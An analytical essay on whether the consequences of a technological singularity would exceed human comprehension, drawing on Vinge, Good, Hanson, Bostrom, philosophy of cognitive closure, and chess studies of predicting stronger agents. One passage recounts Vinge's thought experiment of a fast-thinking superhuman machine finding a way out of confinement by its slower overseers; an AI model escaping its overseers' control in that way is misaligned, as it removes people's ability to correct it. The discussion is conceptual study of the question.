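# Why the consequences of a technological singularity may exceed unaided human comprehension, and what that means for public deliberation

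## The claim and its origin

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. Most accounts center on superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual activity, and most consider machines the most likely way to create one. Many who expect a singularity also claim that people, with only the minds they have now, could not foresee what such an intellect would do to the world and might not be able to follow it even as it happened. The claim matters outside futurology because democratic societies normally debate large decisions before making them, and it is hard to debate consequences that nobody can describe.

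### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense comes from a second-hand account. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form (reprinted in Sandberg, 2009, *An overview of models of technological singularity*). The remark does not mention thinking machines or claim that people would be unable to understand what came after.

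The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

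His argument depends on an unstated premise about how quickly one improvement follows another. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines can keep designing better machines but do so more and more slowly. Thorstad (2024) makes roughly this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that defenders of the hypothesis have not adequately supported the growth assumptions behind their claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

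Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, turned the idea into a claim about comprehension. His paper *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), given at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann had been describing normal progress, which alone would only bring a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. In his view, Good had recognized the runaway growth in intelligence but had not pursued its worst implications. Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile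 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The essay's main argument is an analogy with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. Humans can imagine what would happen and discard the bad options, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Vinge thought that a mind able to run such simulations much faster would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He also thought that more than speed mattered. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a profoundly different kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking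 would produce any human insight.

Science-fiction writers, who work out in detail what technology may do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now led to it in the near future.

The difficulty of writing convincing superhuman characters is some evidence for the claim, but it mostly reflects the demands of fiction. A novelist needs motives and a plot that readers can follow, and could fail to portray a superhuman mind convincingly while knowing a fair amount about what it would do. The analogy is also weak, as Vinge admitted when he wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event. Yet he still discussed what might follow, including human extinction, human-equivalent machines doing menial work inside larger minds, and lives as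 long as the universe could be made to last. These passages suggest that he didn't think the period was completely unknowable.

### One word, several claims

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the idea properly criticised. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open argument on an email list followed. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, observed that "the singularity" lumped together at least three distinct things:

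- **Verticality:** technological progress becomes extremely fast, so that its curve on a graph points almost straight up.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates an intellect greater than the human one.
- **Unpredictability:** people cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom stressed how strong this is, since it means that such knowledge cannot be had at all.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A superintelligence might arrive and change the world gradually, because it would still have to work through factories, laws and other people. Very fast change might be easy to forecast. Bostrom asked whether a singularity would have happened if the first two claims came true and the third failed. He answered that this was only a question about words, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other. He doubted Unpredictability himself and regretted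 that some writers had made it part of the definition, because he thought it tended to stop people thinking. Thorstad's criticism bears on how fast and how far machine intelligence will grow, but even a superintelligence that took a century to arrive could still baffle everyone.

Verticality has a mathematical form, which helps to explain the choice of word. Let X be the stock of knowledge and suppose that it grows according to a rule that Sandberg takes from the economics of growth:

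dX/dt = g·X^φ

Here g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, with a constant percentage rate. If φ is below 1, the percentage rate falls as knowledge accumulates. If φ is above 1, the rate rises as knowledge accumulates, and X reaches infinity at a definite date. With φ = 2 and a starting rate of 5 per cent a year, knowledge doubles in 10 years, reaches four times its initial level after 15 and twenty times after 19, and at year 20 the formula has no finite value. Exponential growth from the same start would multiply knowledge by about 2.7 over the same 20 years.

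No real quantity becomes infinite, and some economists choose their equations to rule this out. Sandberg is less concerned, since a model can fit well for a long time and then leave the range in which it applies. He reads the infinite value as a warning that some other process will take over before that date. Similarly, Vinge (2005) explained in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and nothing there has to become infinite. He took from physics the further suggestion of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is intrinsically less knowable. His claim depends mostly on this second idea, which the mathematics does not support, because people may still have other formulas when one breaks down.

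In the 1990s, Anders Sandberg sorted the meanings differently. The first was the transcension, in which people change into something completely different and unknowable. The second was the inflexion point, where the S-shaped curve of progress is steepest and begins to level off. This is almost the reverse of a wall, since change would slow down afterwards. The third was the prediction horizon, the date after which events become too strange for people to predict or understand much of them. Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas because discussions of it so often ended with the claim that nobody could predict anything, much as a believer might end a discussion by appealing to the will of God. Vinge accepted the prediction horizon as part of what he had meant, but he still preferred "singularity" to "horizon", which suggested to him the technological horizons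 of the past. The human mind had been flexible enough to cope with those. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, expected a change on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

By 2009 Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, with accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon as the main groups. In 2026 the heads of AI companies added their own usage. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* collects several of their statements: in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI said that we were now in it, as did Elon Musk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, repeated this message in October in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Clark (2026) published the text in *Import AI 477* as "Inside the Event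 Horizon".

The lecture's title borrows Vinge's image, but Clark also gave figures for the future. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he presented an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, and described it as such, in which American output rises from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. Even so, if he can put a figure on output four years ahead, he is not describing a wall beyond which nothing can be predicted. Clark and the others seem to mean that progress has sped up and that AI has begun to contribute to its own improvement. They may be right, but Unpredictability does not follow from that.

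The claim that a singularity is unpredictable has two versions. Strong unknowability is the claim that humans can know nothing useful about the world after a singularity. Reduced understandability is the claim that progress driven by superhuman intelligence would be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. Vinge retreated to the second in the 1998 exchange, though he admitted to a lingering intuition in favour of the first, and Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found the weaker version hard to object to. One useful prediction that came true would refute strong unknowability. Reduced understandability is much harder to test, because nobody has said how to measure "qualitatively less". Bostrom pointed out that if strong unknowability were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make a singularity go well, since nobody could anticipate how any present action would affect the world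 after it. Under reduced understandability, people would still have such reasons, but they would have worse information than they are used to.

### Four things that "comprehend" can mean

The claim is that the consequences of a singularity may exceed unaided human comprehension, meaning what people can grasp without help from machines more capable than themselves. "Grasp" covers at least four abilities: predicting what will happen, or how likely it is; explaining why it happens; imagining, at least roughly, what it would be like to be there; and evaluating how good or bad it would be compared with the alternatives.

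People often have one of these without another. An angler with a printed tide table can predict Saturday's high tide to within a few minutes but may not know why most coasts get two high tides a day.

The same distinction between predicting something and understanding it appears in the argument about superhuman minds. In the email exchange of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney pointed out that a butterfly successfully avoids people without understanding them. Its instincts amount to a crude model of large animals that works for the butterfly's purposes. Bostrom made a comparable point about imagination. If we knew that the future held a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible, we would have predicted correctly but would have no idea what those experiences felt like. He allowed that posthumans might in that sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish,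 while remaining predictable in many respects.

Evaluation can fail even where the others succeed. Vinge's 1993 essay has an example, although he used it for another purpose. He argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, or after a few thousand years it will resemble a repeating tape loop. But once it has grown enough, it may have little fellow-feeling for the person it began as. Even if someone told us exactly how this would happen and why, we might not be able to say whether the original person had survived or had been slowly replaced, and so whether to want it.

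"Beyond human comprehension" therefore covers at least four claims. Each rests on a different kind of evidence, and there is no reason to expect them to be all true or all false.

### What deliberation needs

Public deliberation is a reasoned exchange among citizens who have information and time, and it aims to inform a collective decision. An opinion poll does not qualify because respondents never hear each other's reasons, nor does an expert committee, because its members do not take part as citizens.

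When a town has to decide whether to build a flood barrier, residents hear what it would cost and which streets it would protect, question the engineers, and offer reasons that their neighbours can dispute. Most of those reasons combine a prediction of what will follow if the barrier is built with a judgment about whether that is better or worse than what will follow if it isn't. If either part were missing, residents could still report their hopes and fears, but they would have little basis for correcting one another. Hardly any of them need to understand the hydraulics behind the prediction, as long as they have grounds to trust someone who does.

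So the worry about comprehension and democracy concerns only whether citizens can get rough conditional forecasts and attach values to what those forecasts describe. Citizens could settle a fair number of questions with less than that, including who should have the authority to decide and what evidence a developer must show before going further.

Vinge thought the singularity could not be prevented if it was possible at all, because every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures somebody else gets it first. He also wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, like someone starting an avalanche, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. Whether people can usefully deliberate about that choice depends on the strength of the claim. Strong unknowability would leave them nothing to deliberate about, because no one could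 have grounds for preferring one nudge to another. If the claim is only reduced understandability, some nudges are recognisably better than others, and people have to find them and agree on them in time.

That work has become more pressing in 2026, because people inside the laboratories now describe parts of Good's loop as under way. Shivam recounts that Altman wrote in June 2025 of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though Altman made clear that he did not mean a system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy. Clark went further in October and described AI as starting to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. These statements deserve some skepticism because they come from people who sell the technology, but calls from the same industry for a way to slow development are harder to dismiss. In July more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic,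 Google and Meta asked governments to prepare the means to slow frontier development in case that becomes necessary. Two months earlier, in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) had complained that, without a coordinated global slowdown, commercial and geopolitical rivalry was obscuring the stakes for humanity.

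## Whether a lesser mind can understand a greater one

Vinge never set out his case for incomprehension formally, but his 1993 essay and later interviews contain an argument that runs roughly like this:

- A mind can surpass the human one by being faster, or by being a different kind of mind altogether.
- Speed does not turn one kind of mind into another.
- Some minds can never learn what others know, however patiently anyone explains it to them.
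- A superintelligence would be as far beyond people as people are beyond minds like that.

Few people dispute any of this until the final comparison, and there Vinge had to rely on analogies.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished minds that are only faster from minds that are different in kind while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in at home, with only limited data from outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. For every minute the masters experience, the prisoner has almost two years. Vinge had little doubt that someone with that much time would find a way out.

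The prisoner is only weakly superhuman. It would do about 19,000 years of thinking in one outside week, so nobody could keep up with it, but its thoughts would all be of a kind that people can have. It could probably teach people some of what it worked out, because learning an idea usually takes far less time than discovering it. Inventing calculus took some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century, but Damien Sullivan, who took part in the 1998 symposium, recalled learning it at 13 without ever feeling particularly gifted at mathematics.

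Vinge used the example of a sped-up dog to argue that speed alone has limits, since even a thousand years of experience presumably wouldn't teach a dog algebra. Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, agreed that a very fast dog still couldn't play chess or solve differential equations, but he drew a conclusion less favorable to Vinge's view. If speed doesn't deepen a dog's mind, it may not deepen a human-level machine's mind either, so strong superhumanity might be slow to follow from weak superhumanity.

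The comparison with dogs doesn't settle whether people lack anything in the way that dogs lack algebra. Vinge answered with a comparison to a goldfish, in a passage that More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge imagines bringing Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine. He thought someone could explain the modern world to Twain within a day or two, and that Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge expected the singularity to put people in the goldfish's position, whereas past technical progress had put them in Twain's.

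Twain, though, lacks only information, while the goldfish lacks language and, as far as anyone can tell, abstract thought. People facing a superintelligence would still have both. To understand as little as the goldfish does, they would have to lack some further ability that nobody has identified, and the analogy gives no reason to believe one exists.

Vinge was also casual about his choice of animal. His 1998 comparison was with "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)", and these animals differ greatly in how much they can understand of people. A chimpanzee can follow a person's gaze, learn to use tools by watching, and work out which keeper is likely to bring food. If people were like chimpanzees to a superintelligence, they would miss most of what it was doing but still understand some of it, which is close to reduced understandability. Strong unknowability would require people to understand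 as little of a superintelligence as a goldfish understands of people.

Vinge suggested that strongly superhuman minds might be so foreign because they would communicate at far higher rates than humans, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. Human minds are separate, change slowly, and exchange information slowly through speech and writing. He thought a world of superhuman minds would be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume that minds are separate and stable. For example, if a borrower split into five copies and two of them merged with the lender, existing ideas of promising and owing wouldn't settle who had to repay the loan.

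But anyone can understand the question, and people can start to work on it. Vinge wondered whether the rate of communication between two minds might mark where one self ends and another begins. In a short essay of 1996 he looked for models in bacteria, which exchange genes across what look like different species, and in companies, which merge and break up without losing much of their knowledge. So people can describe and reason about his best example of strangeness, even if they can't imagine how such a life would feel. *Satori Before Singularity* similarly argues, with qualifications, that an AI could transcend a specific limit of human cognition and that people can imagine what such an AI might be like.

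### Two replies from 1998

In his reply to Vinge, Robin Hanson argued that one mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. A goldfish lacks both the ability and the knowledge, and would understand a pocket calculator no better than it would understand Mark Twain. Its failure to understand people is therefore very weak evidence about how well one abstract thinker could understand a better one.

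Hanson supported this by noting that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between fairly general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. He thought human cognition was already general enough, and the sciences of mind mature enough, for people to understand a good deal about many possible minds, including some much more capable than ours. He allowed that the best account of new minds might need concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think people couldn't develop those concepts or have someone explain them. As an example, he pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in just a few years.

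He also objected to ranking minds on a single scale, where no creature can understand anything much higher up. Such rankings are common. David Chalmers's *The Singularity*, for example, defines superintelligence as intelligence of far greater than human levels, a natural definition if intelligence comes in levels. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly compares this picture to the ladder of being that people believed in before Darwin, which placed the inferior animals on the rungs below us.

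Hanson and Kelly are right that animal minds can't be ranked on a single scale. A Clark's nutcracker, a North American mountain bird, can find thousands of seeds it buried months earlier, which hardly any person could do. But I don't think Vinge's argument depends on such a scale.

A machine could produce some work that people couldn't understand even if it surpassed them in only one respect, as long as that respect was important and the gap was large.

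One of Hanson's supporting examples is weaker than the rest. He wrote that some very stupid computer systems can understand almost anything that people explain to them in sufficient detail. A payroll program, for example, applies tax rules without error once its programmers have spelled them out, but it doesn't understand what a tax is for. If people could understand a superintelligence only as well as that program understands taxation, Vinge would be right.

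Hanson's other reply was that even if there is a ceiling on how much complexity one person can cope with, people working together aren't bound by it. In the email discussion that followed (Finney and colleagues), Sullivan remarked that, from what he had heard, no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He concluded that companies are already superintelligences of a sort, run by chief executives of ordinary intelligence whose decisions draw on a superhuman amount of prior work.

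Groups can understand things that none of their members do, but only under particular conditions. Engineers can divide up the work of understanding a 747 because other engineers designed it in parts, with a wing team and an engine team that each need to know only a little about the other's work. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's designs would divide into parts small enough for one person to understand. It might have no reason to design them that way unless someone required it.

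Sullivan made a more ambitious argument of his own in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young advocate of the singularity, who believed in "Powers" whose thinking would lie beyond human comprehension. Sullivan pictured all truths as a square, with human knowledge as a tree branching out inside it. A newborn Power might find every branch obvious and quickly grow several more layers, but it would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded person with enough time and desire to learn could perhaps follow it there. He reasoned that people seem able to act as universal computers, which can carry out any computation given the instructions and enough time and memory. He proposed that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility".

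He allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold. He considered this a difference of degree, like the one between an old computer and a new one, rather than a difference in kind, like the one between any computer and a wristwatch. He added wryly that, as a corollary of his thesis, he might never know if he was wrong.

### Vinge's answer

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge understood Hanson's main claim to be that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He admitted that several of the points behind that intuition depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, particularly on analogies with distributed computer systems.

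He then retreated to a weaker claim than the goldfish comparison suggests, that progress would become less understandable. The goldfish comparison is about understanding a mind, which is a different subject. People might understand fairly well what a superintelligence is and what it wants, and still be unable to understand the technologies it produces.

Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, since "qualitatively less understandable" adds something, though less than Vinge had originally promised.

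In the reply, Vinge describes a kind of superhuman mind that he had come to find more plausible over the previous five or ten years. Its self-aware part might be no greater than a human intellect. That part would make decisions using the results of a vast amount of processing below the level of awareness, much as people rely on abilities they can't inspect. The creature would seem a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

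People could understand everything a mind like this said and might still be unable to find out why it was right, because the mind itself might not know. An experienced doctor sometimes senses that a patient is seriously ill before she can name a symptom, and her colleagues understand her even though she can't give them her reasons. On this picture, people would lack explanations for particular judgements, and thinking as abstractly as that mind does would not help them get those explanations.

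Vinge also limited the claim to people as they are now. He agreed that someone who became greater than human would see the singularity as a horizon that recedes with each advance, and he thought that augmented participants might cope easily with the change. But he doubted that this would count as "us" progressing, and compared it with a four-cell embryo growing into a child. Even if the child later learned arithmetic, it would be odd to say that the embryo had come to understand it.

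Vinge still held the stronger claim in a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He said he believed more strongly than most people that we cannot see beyond the singularity. He again used the analogy of a goldfish, which could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

### Ideas that a mind cannot reach

Before Vinge published his essay, philosophers had already been arguing about the missing ingredient in his analogy, an ability that a language-using mind might lack. They call this lack cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn defined it roughly this way. A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if none of the ways in which it forms concepts could lead it to grasp that property or theory. Closure depends on the mind, so something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and something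 closed to a monkey may be open to a person. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it, just as electrons exist whether or not monkeys can conceive of them.

McGinn thought that people cannot understand the explanation of consciousness. He argued that some natural property of the brain must account for experience, but that people have only a few ways to form a concept of it. Introspection reveals only their experiences, and perception reveals the brain as an object in space, without the experiences. Inference from what they perceive doesn't help, because explaining physical observations requires only more physical concepts. People therefore cannot form a concept of the property that connects the brain to experience. McGinn believed that the connection was not miraculous and that a differently built mind might find it unremarkable.

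In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued more generally that there are probably thoughts people are not equipped to think. He inferred this from the fact that any mind that can learn starts with some structure, which makes some hypotheses available to it and not others. Almost every theory of psychology accepts some structure of this kind, even theories on which the mind starts with little more than its senses.

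This seems plausible, but it doesn't tell us what those thoughts are about or whether anything important depends on them. People also can't easily confirm that a problem is closed to them. A problem that goes unsolved for centuries may require concepts they lack, or it may just be hard. Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued that McGinn used "understanding" in two senses. People might fail to understand a theory because they could never represent it in words, equations or any other form, or they might represent it correctly and still find that it never makes intuitive sense to them. Vlerick and Boudry argued that McGinn needed to establish the first kind of failure, but his evidence bears only on the second. Physicists can, for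 example, write down quantum mechanics, calculate with it and test it to many decimal places, yet a fair number of them say they have no intuitive grasp of what it describes.

Their distinction is a good answer to McGinn, but it is only limited comfort to anyone worried about public decisions. If only a few thousand specialists can state a theory and nobody finds it intuitive, everyone else has to take it on trust.

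In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". He argues that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and that this ability has no built-in limit on its subject matter. Other minds could be faster or have more memory, but he thinks people can make up that difference with computers. To Deutsch, insisting that a gap would remain even then amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

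That last step is not yet justified. McGinn claimed only that a fact can have an explanation that some minds cannot take in, not that it has no explanation. Deutsch needs a further reason to think that any mind able to explain some things can explain everything. Like Sullivan, he gets much of his support from the theory of computation.

### Following every step

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine could carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind can, given the other machine's instructions and unlimited time and memory. A person with enough time and paper could do the same. If a superintelligence's thinking is a computation, which some philosophers deny, a person could in principle work through all of it by hand.

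A person who could follow a computation in principle may not have the time to do it. Some computers perform a thousand trillion operations in a second. Someone working through those operations by hand, at one per second and without sleeping, would need about 32 million years.

Even with enough time, a person could work through a superintelligence's computation without understanding the result. John Searle described a similar exercise in 1980, in a paper that Vinge cited among the arguments against machine intelligence. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book, in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued from this that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many philosophers disagree, and a common reply is that the whole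 system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. But hardly anyone on either side says that the man does. A person working through a superintelligence's computation would likewise understand only each rule as it came up, though the whole system might understand the result.

A mathematical proof can be too long for anyone to grasp as a whole, even when every step is easy. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are the same colour. They showed that it can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but no further. Their computer-generated proof took up about 200 terabytes. Someone reading fifty characters a second, day and night, would need a little over 120,000 years to finish it. Mathematicians accept the result because a computer program checked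 the proof.

Even a reader who finished the proof might not know why the limit is 7,824. There may be no reason beyond the enormous list of cases. If so, a superintelligence's only advantage over a person would be getting through the cases faster. Some of what people fail to understand about a superintelligent world might also have no deeper explanation.

Hanson's point about groups applies to proofs that people can divide among themselves. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, and its proof runs to roughly 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Few people, if any, have read all of it. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages. Mathematicians as a group had come to understand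 something that was probably too large for any one of them, but for about twenty years many of them wrongly believed the proof was complete.

Sullivan and Deutsch may well be right that people with unlimited time and memory could understand any idea, but nobody has either. On the forum LessWrong, DragonGod asked in *why do people think humans are stupid* whether an artificial general intelligence could think a thought that no human could understand, even in a billion years. One commenter replied that he had no idea, and that the answer didn't matter for any practical purpose he could think of. He seems to be right, at least about public decisions, because what matters there is how much a citizen can learn about the subject in a few evenings, or an expert in a career.

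How far people could follow a greater mind depends largely on how they group information. Psychologists usually estimate that a person can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. People get around this limit by learning to treat many items as one. A beginner at chess sees a king, a rook and three pawns, while a strong player sees a castled king as a single item and has capacity left for the rest of the board. If people could learn the patterns that a greater mind uses, they might follow it much further than their memory would otherwise allow.

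### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess is one of the few fields where researchers have tried to teach people what a stronger machine knows. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Because it never studied human games, it could have picked up ideas that human players had missed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to people. The journal PNAS published a version of the work in 2025.

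AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers, so a position can have more or less of a concept. To find candidate concepts, they compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for directions that separated the two.

Most directions found in this way are of no use to a human player, so the researchers filtered them for concepts that were new and could be taught. To test whether a concept was new, they compared it with patterns from human games. To test whether it could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same type.

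In the human study, four top grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions that exemplified the concepts. They then studied such positions together with AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new ones. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words, and it isn't clear that anyone could have. All four did better on the final positions than on the first ones. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may hold knowledge that goes beyond what humans know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

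AlphaZero, which outplays every human, had worked out these concepts for itself, and grandmasters improved by studying them. For those concepts, this is decent evidence against the claim that a lesser mind cannot understand a greater one. But the study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on similar positions without AlphaZero's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to the format.

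The filter for teachability matters more, because it discarded concepts that even another neural network could not learn from examples. That made sense for researchers who set out to show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it meant that the grandmasters never saw the concepts they were most likely to find too hard. We therefore can't infer from their success what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, and "ultimately not beyond human grasp" is too broad if it refers to all of it.

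It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. Chess players often learn to find the right kind of move without being able to say why it works. In the terms used earlier, the study measured something closer to prediction than to explanation.

Chess is a favourable case in other ways too. AlphaZero plays the same game as its pupils, with the same aim, so it is closer to Vinge's weakly superhuman mind than to his strongly superhuman one. The pupils were also among the best players in the world. Most people who know the rules would learn very little from the same positions, even if they were shown AlphaZero's moves.

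## What can be predicted about agents smarter than us

Someone who can't follow a stronger mind's reasoning may still predict its actions, or at least their outcome. Chess is good for comparing these two kinds of prediction because game records include both the moves and the result, and ratings measure players' strength.

### Why nobody can call a stronger player's moves

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Suppose that one of its programmers, an ordinary club player, could have predicted all its moves in his head. He could then have played as well as Deep Blue against Kasparov by making the move he predicted at each turn. No ordinary club player can play that well, so he couldn't have predicted all the moves.

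Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Vinge met this problem early in his career, when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

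Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy adds that the result holds even for someone who knows the system's ultimate goals.

The proof rules out only that an unaided person could correctly predict every decision a smarter agent makes, in time to use the answer. A reader of Arbital's entry objected that anyone could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through its program on paper. Doing this for any fast computer would take far too long to be useful, but a second computer running the same program could find the move in time. Yampolskiy accepts that even unaided people may do better than chance.

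Weaker chess players may be able to predict many of a much stronger player's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of neural networks that predict the moves of human players at particular levels on the website Lichess. One version imitates players rated around 1100, well below the site's average of 1525. In positions from human games, it chose the same move as a very strong version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, 57 per cent of the time. It matched Stockfish, a strong engine of a more traditional design, 42 per cent of the time.

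If Maia is a fair stand-in for a weak player, she could guess about half the moves of a program that would easily beat her. Maia may slightly overstate her accuracy, since it picks the move that such players are most likely to make and leaves out their individual lapses. Many of the correct guesses are easy ones, such as recapturing a piece, and the moves she missed would probably include the ones that beat her. If she had a 57 per cent chance of guessing each move, and the guesses were independent, she would get forty in a row right about once in six billion attempts.

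Greater skill can make some moves easier to predict. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later version of the system, reports that good human moves are easier to predict than blunders, because players try to avoid mistakes and the mistakes they make are more random.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Google DeepMind, 2024) tested something close to the converse of Vinge's Principle. Researchers trained a network on positions from 10 million games to predict how highly the chess engine Stockfish would score each legal move. Learning to predict this stronger player's judgements fairly well was enough for the network to play at grandmaster level without searching ahead, with a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people.

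### Why the result is easier to call

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict whether the car will turn left or right, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As we become more confident that a chess program is strong, we become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

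A forecast of a chess game's result does not have to be built up from forecasts of the moves. Suppose you wrote down the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program chose its moves at random with those probabilities. You would have the same expectations about either program's next move, yet you would bet on Deep Blue against a grandmaster and bet heavily against the random program. If Deep Blue made a move you thought unlikely, you would suspect that it had found something you had missed, whereas you would assume the same move from the random program was a blunder. Your bets differ because you know that Deep Blue selects moves for their effect on the result, which a list of move probabilities leaves out.

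A system doesn't need much intelligence for us to predict its outcome without predicting its actions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and the number of guests. The same is true of any system that corrects itself towards a target. But knowing the target isn't enough if conditions are beyond what the system can handle. With the windows open in January, the room may stay cold whatever the thermostat's setting.

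### The Elo example

Chess federations commonly measure strength with the Elo rating system, named after Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is d points above her opponent's, the formula in the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1 and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, the power of ten is 0.01 and the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

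If an amateur rated 1800 played a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2600, she could expect to score about one point, perhaps from two draws and 98 losses. She could work this out before the first game, even though she couldn't reliably predict the grandmaster's next move. Berg points out in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that an expected score is not the same as a probability of winning, because some games are drawn.

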